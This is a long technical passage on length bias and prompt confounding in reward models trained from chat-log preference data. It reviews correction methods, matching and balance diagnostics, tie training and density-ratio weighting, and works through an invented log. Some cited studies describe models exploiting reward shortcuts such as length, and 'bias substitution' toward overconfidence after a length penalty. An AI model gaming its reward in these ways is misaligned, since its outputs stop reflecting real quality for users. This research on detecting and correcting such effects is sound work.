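| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Length-balanced | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

Balancing lowered accuracy by about three points, and errors in the last column more than doubled. Bu and colleagues call the pairs in that column "length-sensitive" and give as examples prompts that call for detail, such as a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old. But in their appendix they define the group as every pair in which the chosen response was not the shorter one. A model that always picked the longer response would make almost no errors on these pairs and would be wrong on all the others, so any model that stops relying on length will do worse on this group. The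 increase therefore doesn't show that balancing fails on a particular kind of prompt.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) make this argument about their own method in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Their method also lost accuracy on pairs where the chosen response was longer and gained accuracy where the rejected response was longer. Pairs of the first kind made up 58% of their test set, so a preference for length raises overall accuracy there too. They regard the loss as a sign that the model has stopped using a shortcut, while Bu and colleagues regard it as damage. Test accuracy can't show which view is right, because the people who labelled the test set may also prefer longer responses.

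Bu and colleagues also used each reward model to train a language model. Responses averaged 198 tokens before this training, 125 after training with the balanced reward model, and 261 after training with the ordinary one. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the balanced version's answers in 25% of comparisons and the ordinary version's in 45%. This suggests that balancing went too far, though automatic judges can also favour long answers.

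The adaptive model gives each response a quality score and a length score, and adds them with a weight that depends on the prompt:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) · length(x, y)

Length can then count for more in an explanation than in a factual lookup. The language model trained with this reward model won 37% of comparisons against the ordinary version and lost 28%, and its responses averaged 228 tokens. The reward model's accuracy advantage did not carry over to two other base models, where it scored slightly below the ordinary reward model (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%).

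### Taking length out of the reward

Other methods keep the pairs unchanged and change the training. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a causal diagram in which length directly affects the human label. They want a reward that would stay the same if only the response's length changed. Testing this directly would take two versions of each response, which are hard to produce, so they use a weaker condition, that rewards be statistically independent of length. They sort responses into bins by length and, during training, penalize differences between the reward distributions of any two bins.

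The paper acknowledges that making reward independent of length is necessary, but not sufficient, to keep an answer's score from changing with its length. A reward model could give +1 to long writing answers and short coding answers, and −1 to short writing answers and long coding answers. If all four kinds were equally common, long and short answers would have the same distribution of rewards, yet switching an answer between long and short would always change its score. The condition can also be too strict, because an accurate reward will depend on length if better answers really are longer. A variant that applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses partly allows for this, since the two groups may then differ in length.

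Zhao and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model and then fit a small network that predicts its rewards from length alone. They then alternate between the two, training the reward model to predict human choices without correlating with the small network's output. The fitted curve rose steeply for short responses and flattened for longer ones, and in some cases it fell slightly for the longest. A fixed deduction per token would therefore correct too little among short responses and too much among long ones.

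Both penalties pool responses to different prompts, which causes a problem even when both responses in each training pair answer the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to all answers to writing prompts, and these answers are also longer. Its rewards will correlate with length even if it ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly. Training can remove the correlation harmlessly by lowering every writing score, but it can also do so by penalising longer answers to the same prompt, which is harmful. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) warn in *One Bias After Another* that corrections judged by pooled statistics may not work when a reward model chooses among several answers to one prompt.

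Their own test varies length while holding correctness fixed. For school mathematics problems, they generated a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. All five reward models they tested failed, in different directions. An older one strongly favoured wordy answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent this, penalised them and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy right one. They reduced the gap between concise and wordy answers, without lowering accuracy on the concise ones, by subtracting the direction in the model's internal representation that separates the two.

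Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, build the same distinction into the training data. Some pairs have similar content but different lengths, and others have different content but similar lengths. Such pairs can separate a preference for length from the value of content, provided that rewriting a response to change its length doesn't also change its content.

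Wang, Donoway and Murfet instead gave each existing pair a weight, chosen to improve results on the RM-Bench benchmark. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where length and formatting favoured the wrong answer, and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where they favoured the right one. Where both answers had the same style, it fell from 70.6% to 69.1%. The reweighted model relied much less on style but was no better at judging content.

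### When one correction creates another bias

Success at removing length bias may also hide a new problem. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning with a reward that fell as responses grew:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8). The penalty shortened responses as intended. It also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty (λ = 0), confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the changes.

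Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. Length, confidence and flattery each partly predict the reward model's score, so when one no longer raises the score, training pushes harder on the others. In this case there may also be a more direct cause, since hedges and qualifications take up tokens and are easy to cut.

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, but a language model trained with it will write different responses, on which the corrected reward may be wrong in new ways. In their main theorem, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in it. Testing on the trained model's own responses, while tracking several biases at once, can distinguish these outcomes. Lamparth and colleagues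 also reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it.

The same risk applies to matched pairs. If we keep only the random pairs from the invented log whose responses are both long or both short, length no longer predicts which response is preferred, and the share of pairs that combine writing with coding falls from 58% to 39%. But the writing response is still preferred in 84.5% of these mixed pairs, so a reward model can still learn to penalise code.

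### Training on ties

Another remedy adds pairs that have no right answer. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, first analyse how DPO comes to rely on features that don't affect quality. Their result is simplest with one content feature and one irrelevant feature, here length. Let μ_c and μ_s be the average differences in content and length between chosen and rejected responses, and ρ the correlation between the two differences, all scaled so that the average squared differences are 1. When reward differences are small, the weight that DPO puts on length is approximately

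θ_s = (2/β) · (μ_s − ρμ_c) / (1 − ρ²)

Moya and colleagues conclude that this weight is generally not zero if chosen responses are longer on average or if length correlates with content. The exception is when μ_s = ρμ_c, which means that chosen responses are longer only to the extent that better content is longer. The weight is nonzero if raters reward length itself, or if length reveals something about the content that the model can't otherwise detect. It is also nonzero in the random pairs from the invented log, where the chosen responses are more often long although they don't differ in quality from the rejected ones.

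More data of the same kind leaves these averages unchanged. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a summary of the work, reports a test in which the irrelevant features were misleading. A neural network's accuracy was about 25% with both 2,000 and 128,000 training pairs.

A tie is a pair of equally good responses to one prompt that differ only in irrelevant features, with the label assigned at random. Any weight on length makes the model confident about these pairs, and it will be wrong half the time, so training reduces the weight. If a share α of the data consists of ordinary pairs, the theory limits the remaining weight to a fraction

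αv / (αv + (1 − α)t)

of the original, where v and t are the variances of the irrelevant feature's differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. With three ordinary pairs for every tie, and five times as much variance in the ties, at most 37.5% of the weight remains.

To test this on a language model, Moya and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age and the size of the lobby only correlated with quality in the training data. On data like the training set, the model scored about 92% after either ordinary DPO or training with ties. When the researchers reversed the correlation, accuracy fell to 64.2% with ordinary DPO and 86.7% with ties.

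A tie has no effect if the model gives both responses the same reward, so Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, ranked ties by the size of the reward gap in a model trained without them. On a similar hotel task, the 500 ties with the largest gaps gave 92.1% accuracy under reversed correlations, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. How to construct reliable ties outside such controlled tasks remains an open question.

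Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarisation, and that variants of DPO that explicitly model the probability of a tie avoided this decline. This may be because two equally good translations can have different strengths, and randomly labelling one as preferred teaches the model to ignore those strengths along with the style.

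Chat logs don't contain ties either. Two thumbs-ups on similar prompts mean both users were satisfied, but one response may still be better than the other. Bansal and colleagues' judges usually found one response better even when both had won or both had lost. A developer would have to make the ties, for instance by padding an approved response without adding information and pairing it with the original under the same prompt.

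### A length limit when the prompts differ

A simpler rule is to discard pairs whose responses differ too much in length. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Japanese language models whose developers used this rule for DPO. They sampled four responses to each prompt, had another model score them, and paired the best with the worst if the best scored well and the gap was large enough. To limit length bias, they then dropped every pair in which one final answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other.

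This is a caliper, like the maximum distance between prompts in retrieval, but applied to a feature of the response. It limits the size of the length difference but doesn't balance its direction. The chosen response could be 1.4 times as long as the rejected one in every remaining pair, and the model could still learn that longer is better. The length balancing that Bu and colleagues tested instead allows large differences, as long as they occur equally often in both directions. The LLM-jp-4 rule also discards pairs in which the worse answer was short because it left out half of what the user asked for.

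In the LLM-jp-4 pairs, both responses answer the same prompt, so a large difference in length at least reflects something about the responses. The same is true of the pairs that Bu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Moya and colleagues used for training. Their results show how content and taste can be confused with each other, but not how the prompt can confound length, which is an additional problem in matched pairs.

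When the prompts differ, requiring similar lengths can even make a comparison less fair. Suppose a good answer to an easy coding prompt takes 100 words and a good answer to a hard one takes 400. The 1.5 rule would reject this pair because one answer is four times as long as the other. It would keep a padded 200-word answer to the easy prompt paired with an unfinished 250-word answer to the hard one, because their lengths are similar, even though both answers are worse than usual for their prompts.

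The developer needs to equalise the length that each prompt calls for. As with pass rates, the developer can estimate this from several new responses to each prompt, by averaging their lengths. Matching on this average removes the prompt's influence on length without forcing the two responses to be equally long. A 300-word answer to a prompt that usually gets 150 words can then be compared with a typical answer to a prompt with a similar average. The developer can't tell from matching prompts whether the longer answer's extra words were useful or merely impressed the user.

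## Checking whether the two sides are comparable

A developer can check a set of matched pairs by comparing the prompts of the chosen responses with those of the rejected ones, which requires no new ratings. If one side still has more hard prompts or more requests for code, a reward model can learn that difference instead of what makes a response good. Medical researchers routinely publish such comparisons, usually as a table of patients' characteristics before and after matching, but no published set of preference pairs seems to include one.

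The developer first lists the variables to check, then compares the two sides on them across the whole log before matching and again in the matched data. The developer then examines the differences within individual pairs and counts what the matching discarded. If any of these checks reveals a problem, the developer changes the matching and repeats the comparison.

### What belongs on the list

Yao and colleagues distinguish pre-treatment variables, which the treatment can't affect, from post-treatment variables, such as a lab test after a patient has taken a medicine. In a chat log, the treatment is the response, so the pre-treatment variables include the prompt's topic, length and language, the date, and the number of earlier turns. The prompt's difficulty is also a pre-treatment variable if the developer estimates it from fresh attempts at the prompt. The length of the response and the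 user's next message are post-treatment variables because both depend on what the system wrote.

The list of variables to compare should include some that the program did not use for matching. If a program pairs prompts only when they share a topic, the two sides will match on topic even if they differ in other ways. *Assessing Balance*, a guide for the matching software package MatchIt, describes a setting that adds such variables to the balance table.

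### Means, variances and distributions

The usual measure is the standardised mean difference,

d = (m⁺ − m⁻) / √[(v⁺ + v⁻)/2]

where m⁺ and v⁺ are the mean and variance of a variable among the prompts of the chosen responses, and m⁻ and v⁻ are the same quantities for the rejected ones. Dividing by the typical spread puts variables with different units on one scale. For a yes/no variable, the mean is the share p of prompts that have the feature, and SAS's *The PSMATCH Procedure*, another software guide, gives the variance as p(1 − p). In the invented log, 70% of the approved responses and 30% of the disapproved ones concern writing, so the difference in topic before matching is

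(0.70 − 0.30) / √[(0.21 + 0.21)/2] = 0.87

MatchIt's documentation recommends values below 0.1, and below 0.05 for variables that may strongly affect the outcome. It also advises keeping the same denominator before and after matching, so that d changes only when the means do. In 2001, the statistician Donald Rubin proposed a looser limit of 0.25 as a condition for trusting a regression to remove the remaining difference. These limits are conventions, and statisticians have not settled on one.

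They also come from studies that compare treated with untreated people. In such a study, a difference in age does little harm if age hardly affects recovery. Matched preference pairs divide the data by outcome, so a difference between the two sides already means that the variable predicts approval. We can work out how large a false preference each value of d produces if all responses are equally good and a program pairs them at random:

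| Difference in topic (d) | Writing, chosen side | Writing, rejected side | Writing response preferred, in pairs that mix topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| 0.10 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 55.0% |
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 43.8% | 62.2% |
| 0.87 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |

By this standard, a threshold of 0.25 is too lenient, and 0.1 is tolerable for common kinds of prompt but less safe for rare ones. If legal questions make up 2% of the chosen side and 1% of the rejected side, d is only 0.08, but the answer to the legal question will be preferred in 67% of the pairs that combine a legal question with another kind of prompt.

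The two sides can have the same mean but different distributions. Suppose prompts average 100 words on both sides, with a standard deviation of 20 words on the chosen side and 60 on the rejected side. The rejected side then has more one-line prompts and more very long ones, and both may be harder to answer well. The standardised mean difference is zero, but the variance ratio (one side's variance divided by the other's) is 400/3,600 = 0.11. The usual guideline, also from Rubin, is a ratio between 0.5 and 2.

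A plot can show where two distributions differ. One common kind has a curve for each side, showing the share of prompts shorter than each length. The largest vertical gap between the two curves, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

MatchIt's own example, which uses data from a job-training programme, shows why comparing averages alone is not enough. After matching, participants and non-participants had similar average earnings in 1974 ($2,096 and $2,336, a standardised difference of 0.05). But 71% of participants had earned nothing that year, compared with 49% of non-participants, a standardised difference of 0.48.

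### Why significance tests mislead

A significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This probability, the p-value, depends heavily on the amount of data. Suppose that in a million pairs, 50.2% of the chosen prompts and 50.0% of the rejected ones contain a question mark. The standardised difference is a negligible 0.004, yet the p-value is about 0.005, which most researchers would call significant. With 50 pairs and shares of 60% and 44%, the standardised difference is a worrying 0.32, but the p-value is about 0.1.

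Matching also makes significance tests of balance harder to interpret, because it discards data. Discarding responses at random would tend to raise the p-values without making the two sides any more alike. MatchIt therefore reports no significance tests of balance. Its guide also describes balance as a property of the data at hand, not of some wider population.

Small datasets will still contain some imbalance by chance. With 600 pairs, about one variable in twenty would have a standardised difference above 0.11 even if a coin flip decided each prompt's side. A long table will therefore contain a few such values. A reward model can learn from a chance imbalance just as it can from a systematic one.

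### Inside the pairs, and outside them

The two sides can have similar averages even when many pairs are poorly matched. In the job-training data, 71% of the participants and 70% of their matches had no school diploma. But MatchIt's average difference within pairs implies that about 39% of the pairs matched someone who had a diploma with someone who didn't.

For preference data, such mixed pairs mostly add noise if the easier prompt is on the chosen side as often as on the rejected side. Moved-prompt pairs are more fragile because the borrowed response also has to fit the question. A developer should therefore look at the full range of distances between paired prompts and read some of the pairs whose prompts are farthest apart.

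Counting the discarded responses by topic and rating shows which population the remaining pairs describe. In the invented log, exact matching on topic discards 800 responses, 400 approved ones about writing and 400 disapproved ones about code, so writing falls from 70% of the chosen side to half.

If the program reuses responses, the number of pairs overstates how much data there is. In MatchIt's example, 185 participants were matched to 82 others, some of them used many times. Those 82 carried about as much information as 46 people used equally often, so their effective sample size was about 46. For items with weights w, the effective sample size is (Σw)²/Σw². In the invented log, matching all 1,000 approved responses to random disapproved ones on the same topic, with reuse, would give the rejected side an effective sample size of about 360.

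### A classifier that sees only the prompts

A classifier can search the full text of the prompts for differences, including ones that nobody thought to put in a balance table. The developer trains it to pick, from the two prompts in each pair, the one whose response was chosen. The prompts are shown in random order and without the responses. If they contain no clue about which response was chosen, the classifier will be right about half the time on new pairs.

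The training and test pairs must not share prompts or users. Otherwise, if the program reused a disapproved response dozens of times, the classifier could memorise that this response is always on the rejected side. It also helps if the classifier reads the text itself or uses a different encoder from the one that retrieved the pairs. Retrieval has already matched the prompts using that encoder, so the remaining differences are likely to be ones it captures badly. With 600 test pairs, chance typically moves the accuracy by about two percentage points.

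In a medical study, a model that can tell treated from untreated patients may be relying on something that doesn't affect their recovery. MatchIt therefore also recommends the prognostic score, which predicts how each patient would fare without treatment, and cites evidence that imbalance in this score is closely correlated with bias. In matched preference pairs, predicting which prompt belongs to the chosen response means predicting which kind of prompt gets more approval, so the classifier estimates the prompt effect b(x) and gains nothing from differences that don't affect approval.

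An accuracy well above 50% is stronger evidence that the two sides differ than an accuracy near 50% is that they are comparable, because a poor classifier can also score near 50%. After exact matching on topic, a classifier given each coding prompt's true difficulty would pick the right prompt in 74% of the coding pairs. A classifier that estimated difficulty correctly only three times in four would be right in 62%.

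Some tests need no training. The cross-match test, which MatchIt lists among measures of overall balance, pairs all the prompts by similarity, regardless of side, then counts the pairs with one prompt from each side. If the sides are alike, about half the pairs will be mixed. In the invented log, if prompts of the same topic and difficulty were paired, about 38% of the pairs would be mixed.

### Auditing the invented log

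Before matching, topic has a standardised difference of 0.87, and exact matching on topic reduces this to 0. A developer who checked nothing else would stop there. But 83% of the approved coding responses answer easy prompts, compared with 36% of the disapproved ones, and the standardised difference is

(0.833 − 0.357) / √[(0.139 + 0.230)/2] = 1.11

This is larger than the difference in topic ever was, and a check on topic can't reveal it. If the program draws partners at random within each topic, the expected results are as follows:

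| | Random pairs | Same topic | Same topic and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Difference in topic | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in difficulty, within coding | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 |
| Best possible accuracy from prompts alone | 75% | 62% | 50% |
| Hard coding prompts among all prompts used | 25% | 20% | 8% |

The difference in difficulty would look smaller if the developer calculated it over all 600 same-topic pairs, because the writing pairs dilute the imbalance. Across those pairs, hard prompts make up 8% of the chosen side and 32% of the rejected side, a standardised difference of 0.62. Checks within each topic therefore show the imbalance more clearly than a single check over all the pairs.

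Even with the perfect difficulty label assumed in the last column, 400 of the 450 disapproved responses to hard prompts have no partner, because users approved only 50. The pairs are fair, but they contain little information about the prompts where the system most needs to improve.

The accuracies also show how a developer could choose the wrong dataset. All the responses in this log are equally good, so any accuracy above 50% comes from the prompts. If the developer built pairs in all three ways and kept the set on which a reward model best predicted held-out pairs, they would keep the randomly paired set.

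### How well text matching works

In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2018) had people judge the quality of automatic matches. They matched 1,796 Fox News articles with 1,565 from CNN using 130 methods, each combining one of 26 ways of turning text into numbers with one of five distance measures. The methods produced 30,647 different pairs, 77% of which came from only one method. People rated a sample of 505 pairs from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (the same event), with about nine ratings per pair.

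A coarse match on ten topics produced 1,605 pairs with an estimated average match-quality rating of 1.4, while a finer match on 30 topics produced 50 pairs averaging 5.7. Matching by the cosine distance between word counts worked best, and one version produced 582 pairs averaging 7.1. Word counts also did better than Word2Vec embeddings, but this may not hold for newer encoders, which take account of a word's context.

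Mozer and colleagues then used the ratings to train a model that predicts match quality from the various distances. Its predictions for 472 new pairs had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ratings. A developer could do the same for prompts by having people rate a few hundred pairs and using a model to score the rest. The developer would need to write the raters' instructions carefully, because recognising that two articles cover the same event is much easier than judging whether two coding questions are equally hard. For hospital notes, the researchers scored similarity with a list of medical concepts drawn up with the help of professionals, rather than relying on untrained raters.

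Those notes concerned 2,401 intensive-care patients with sepsis, about half of whom had a heart ultrasound. The researchers first matched patients on recorded numbers such as age and lab results, which left a large imbalance in the nurses' notes. Before matching, the notes mentioned Lasix, a drug for heart failure, for 10% of the scanned patients and 28% of the others. Matching on the numbers narrowed this gap only slightly, but adding the text of the notes to the match narrowed it considerably.

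However, adding the text hardly changed the estimated effect of the scan on survival, which was 1.3 percentage points before matching, 4.8 after matching on numbers and 5.0 after matching on the text as well. Better balance on a variable can leave the result almost unchanged, and the only way to find out is to compare the estimates.

Some evidence also supports matching with modern embeddings. *Causal Matching with Text Embeddings* (2023) compares papers submitted to a machine-learning conference before and after it began hiding authors' names from reviewers. Judges preferred the embedding-based matches to those from two simpler methods, one of them random, in about 70% of cases. Those methods are easy to beat, and a match that experts find sensible may still pair a strong paper with a weak one.

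Roberts, Stewart and Nielsen (2020), in *Adjusting for Confounding with Text Matching*, argue that no single measure of balance suits every text. They check whether the words and topics that differed most before matching still differ afterwards. They also compare sequences of characters, which their matching ignores, and read pairs side by side. In one application, they match censored posts on Chinese social media with similar uncensored ones. Both posts in one pair concern protests in the city of Shifang, but the censored one is an angry account of the police and the uncensored one reads like an official notice that the disputed project has been cancelled. Reading the two posts reveals this difference, which a comparison of topics would miss.

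They also report how matching changed their samples. In a study of citations in international relations, the matched articles by women were on average three years older than the full set of articles by women, and their authors were more likely to have tenure. For preference pairs, the corresponding check is a table comparing the matched approved responses with the unmatched ones.

### Matching on a single score

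As a shortcut, a program could use the output of a prompt-only classifier to pair any two prompts whose responses are equally likely to win approval, instead of looking for similar prompts. For own-prompt pairs this is enough in principle, because the two prompt effects cancel even if one prompt is for a recipe and the other is for tax advice. Medical researchers do something similar with the propensity score, the probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the treatment.

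King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that propensity score matching often makes balance worse. Two patients with the same score can differ in every characteristic that went into it. Once the worst matches are gone, the remaining scores are nearly equal, so a stricter caliper discards patients more or less at random with respect to everything else, which increases imbalance. For example, two groups that each contain one man and one woman are perfectly balanced on sex. If we randomly keep one person from each group, half the time we are left comparing a man with a woman.

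In their simulations, King and Nielsen estimated the same treatment effect with 512 regression models. As they tightened the caliper on the propensity score, the models' estimates first moved closer together and then spread apart again. When they matched on the characteristics themselves, the estimates kept moving closer together. In data from two published studies, on civic education in Kenya and on cuts in foreign aid, tightening the caliper on the score increased imbalance from the start. King and Nielsen found similar patterns in nearly all of more than 20 unpublished datasets, although matching on the score helped at first in a few with very large initial differences.

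A defender of propensity scores can answer that matching on them is meant to produce comparable groups, not close pairs. King and Nielsen accept that the problem shrinks in very large samples, and they exempt other uses of the score, such as weighting. *Evaluating Different Covariate Balancing Methods* (Fukui, 2023) follows up on their argument with simulations that compare how well five matching and weighting techniques balance the groups and reduce bias. For preference data, the safest response to the dispute is to follow King and Nielsen's advice and plot imbalance against the number of discarded items, which shows whether a stricter caliper reduces imbalance.

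Roberts and colleagues use the score alongside similarity. They note that the score alone could pair a post about protests with a pornographic one, because censors are equally likely to remove both. They tested the combination on real articles with simulated outcomes. The true effect was −0.2, and the confounder was whether an article used quantitative methods.

| Matching on | Average error in the estimated effect |
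|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.113 |
| Topics | −0.034 |
| Words that predict treatment | −0.032 |
| Both | −0.022 |

Matching on both removed about 80% of the error even though the program had no data on the confounder itself, but it also left out more than a third of the treated articles. The equivalent for matched preference pairs would be to require similar prompts and, among those, similar predicted approval. This would also suit moved-prompt pairs, for which a score alone is useless.

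### Differences that matching should leave alone

A balance table for preference pairs should list features of the prompt separately from features of the response, because only the prompt features should be equal on the two sides. In most matched studies, any remaining difference between the groups is a warning. Here the groups are approved and disapproved responses, as in a case–control study, so the responses themselves should differ. If 40% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones contain a worked example, the examples may be one reason for the approval.

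In epidemiology, overmatching means matching cases and controls on something that should have been left free to vary. The clearest example is matching on a consequence of the response. Suppose half the answers to a set of similar coding prompts contain working code and half contain broken code. Users report an error after 10% of the working answers and 80% of the broken ones. They approve 20% of the answers with a reported error and 80% of the others. Overall, they approve 74% of the working answers and 32% of the broken ones, so in preference pairs with one of each, the working answer is preferred 86% of the time. If the program pairs only responses with the same error status, that figure falls to 50%, and the pairs no longer contain any evidence that working code is better.

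A developer could easily make this mistake, because feedback records can contain the whole conversation, and an embedding of the full record would include the user's complaint. The program should embed only the text that came before the rated response.

Mozer and colleagues took a similar precaution when they studied political slant in the news. To compare how outlets covered the same stories, they matched articles only on nouns and verbs, to avoid matching on language closely related to slant. Prompts don't need this filter, as long as they are matched without their responses.

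Some variables shouldn't be matched on even though they are fixed before the response. Suppose a service assigns each user at random to an old or a new model, and users approve 40% of the old model's answers and 60% of the new one's. In pairs with one answer from each model, the new model's answer is preferred 69% of the time, and this preference is real. Matching on the model would remove it. Roberts and colleagues add that matching on a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment can amplify the bias from other confounders.

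If a company replaces a model for everyone at once, matching on the date removes the improvement in the answers along with any change in the raters. Ignoring the date leaves both in the pairs.

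## Correcting the imbalance, or avoiding matched pairs

When a balance table shows too many writing prompts on the approved side, a developer can look for better matches or weight the disapproved examples so that their prompts have the same mix. Some training methods use each rating separately and don't need pairs. A developer can also have a language model write the response missing from the log. These remedies rest on different assumptions, and several leave the prompt effect unchanged.

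### Predicting ratings instead of ranking pairs

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train a language model to predict the ratings themselves. They take DPO's implicit reward, r = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], as the log-odds of a thumbs-up. For an approved response with reward r⁺ and a disapproved one with reward r⁻, the loss is

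−log σ(r⁺) − log σ(−r⁻)

Each term involves only one response, so a program can average the first term over all approved examples and the second over all disapproved ones without pairing them.

The link to DPO comes from multiplying out two brackets. The classifier's loss is the logarithm of the left-hand side of

[1 + exp(−r⁺)] · [1 + exp(r⁻)] = 1 + exp(r⁻ − r⁺) + exp(−r⁺) + exp(r⁻)

and the DPO loss for the same two responses is the logarithm of the first two terms on the right. The remaining terms are positive, so the classifier's loss is always the larger of the two, and lowering it puts a lower ceiling on the DPO loss.

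The classifier's loss is an upper bound on the DPO loss, but it can be far above it. If the approved response has a reward of 3 and the disapproved response has a reward of 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classifier's loss is 1.36, nearly all of it because the disapproved response has a positive reward. Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a number δ from both rewards, which leaves their difference and the DPO loss unchanged. The gap between the two losses is smallest when δ is midway between the two rewards. In this example δ is 2, and the classifier's loss falls to 0.63. Without pairs there is no such midpoint, so they set δ halfway between the average reward of the approved examples and that of the disapproved ones, and update it during training.

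They first tested this reward shift on two datasets of same-prompt pairs, with two base models. The plain classifier did worse than DPO. Adding the shift improved it considerably, and it then beat DPO in two of the four combinations of dataset and model.

The proof, however, takes both averages over the same prompts. Jung and colleagues point out that a real log breaks this assumption. Their example is a system good at writing and poor at coding, much like the one behind the invented log. A single δ can't correct this mismatch, because it shifts the rewards for every prompt by the same amount.

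### Weighting the disapproved examples

Their remedy is to multiply the loss of each disapproved example by the density ratio

w(x) = p⁺(x) / p⁻(x)

where p⁺(x) and p⁻(x) are the frequencies of prompt x on the approved and disapproved sides. To estimate it, they train a second classifier to tell from the prompt alone which side an example comes from, and use its odds for the approved side as the weight. This works as it stands only if the log has equal numbers of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. With nine thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, a prompt that is equally common on both sides would have odds of 9 instead of 1, so the developer would have to divide all the odds by 9.

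Dividing each task's share of the approved responses by its share of the disapproved responses gives the weights for the disapproved side. In the invented log, these are 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 for writing and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 for coding. The 300 disapproved writing responses then count as 700 and the 700 disapproved coding responses as 300, which matches the mix on the approved side.

Uneven weights make the data less informative. They reduce the effective sample size of the 1,000 disapproved examples to about 568, which is still better than the figure of about 360 under random matching on topic with reuse.

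Weighting also handles a problem that DPO could not. Once weighting makes a prompt's approved and disapproved examples equally common, the classifier learns each response's log-odds of approval minus the log-odds for the prompt as a whole. The prompt effect b(x) appears in both terms and cancels, as it does in a same-prompt pair. In the invented log, the result is correctly zero for every response.

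This assumes that the weights reflect everything about the prompt that affects approval. If they reflect only topic, the difference in difficulty remains. At the start of training, when every reward is zero, the classifier raises each approved response and lowers each disapproved one with the same force. DPO does the same with own-prompt pairs. Subtracting the weighted number of disapproved responses from the number of approved ones therefore gives the net push on each kind of answer:

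| Training data | Writing | Coding, easy | Coding, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | +400 | 0 | −400 |
| Single ratings, unweighted | +400 | 0 | −400 |
| Pairs matched on topic, without reuse | 0 | +143 | −143 |
| Single ratings, weighted by topic | 0 | +143 | −143 |
| Single ratings, weighted by topic and difficulty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every entry should be zero because all the responses are equally good. Using single ratings instead of pairs doesn't change the confounding at the start of training. Unweighted single ratings give the same initial push as random pairs, and single ratings weighted by topic give the same initial push as pairs matched on topic. The methods diverge later in training.

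With a perfect difficulty label, the weights are 2.33 for writing, 1 for easy coding and 0.11 for hard coding, and the effective sample size drops only slightly, to 529. The 450 disapproved answers to hard prompts then have no more total weight than the 50 approved ones.

Jung and colleagues estimate the ratio by logistic regression on embeddings from a fixed encoder with 137 million parameters, so the weights can't correct for anything the encoder misses. The regression still has an advantage over retrieval with the same encoder, because it can find the direction in which approval varies. It is in effect the prompt-only classifier from the balance checks, used here for weighting, which King and Nielsen exempt from their criticism of matching on a single score.

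The method also assumes that the two sides differ only in their prompts. If most thumbs-downs date from an older version of the system, or come from people with different tastes, the responses to a given prompt will differ between the sides in ways that weighting by prompt cannot correct.

### How the weights performed

To test the weights, Jung and colleagues created an imbalance. They took approved responses from a part of UltraFeedback made up of conversations people had shared from ChatGPT, and disapproved responses from a part made up of conventional language tasks. They varied the share b of the training data that came from prompts with both an approved and a disapproved response. When b is 1, the data are perfectly balanced, and when b is 0, the approved and disapproved responses have no prompts in common.

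At b = 0.25, the shared conversations supply 87.5% of the approved side and 12.5% of the disapproved side. After training on this mixture, KTO and the unweighted classifier did worse on the conventional tasks than the starting model. The weighted classifier did better than the starting model at every setting. This is direct evidence that imbalance between prompts can damage a model, and that weighting can prevent the damage when the kinds of prompt are easy to tell apart.

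At that setting, the correct weights would be 7 and 0.14, which would leave the disapproved side with an effective sample size of about 16% of its actual size. This may explain why, on the shared conversations, weighting helped most when b was high, even though there was less imbalance to correct. At b = 0 there would be nothing to weight, because no conversation would have a disapproved response.

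A second set of tests came closer to a real log. The team built a separate dataset from the UltraFeedback responses of each of three chat models, counting a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. Some kinds of task had roughly equal numbers of each, while question answering and the conventional tasks had mostly thumbs-downs. Weighting improved the result for both base models tested on all three datasets. KTO failed to improve the smaller base model on two of the three.

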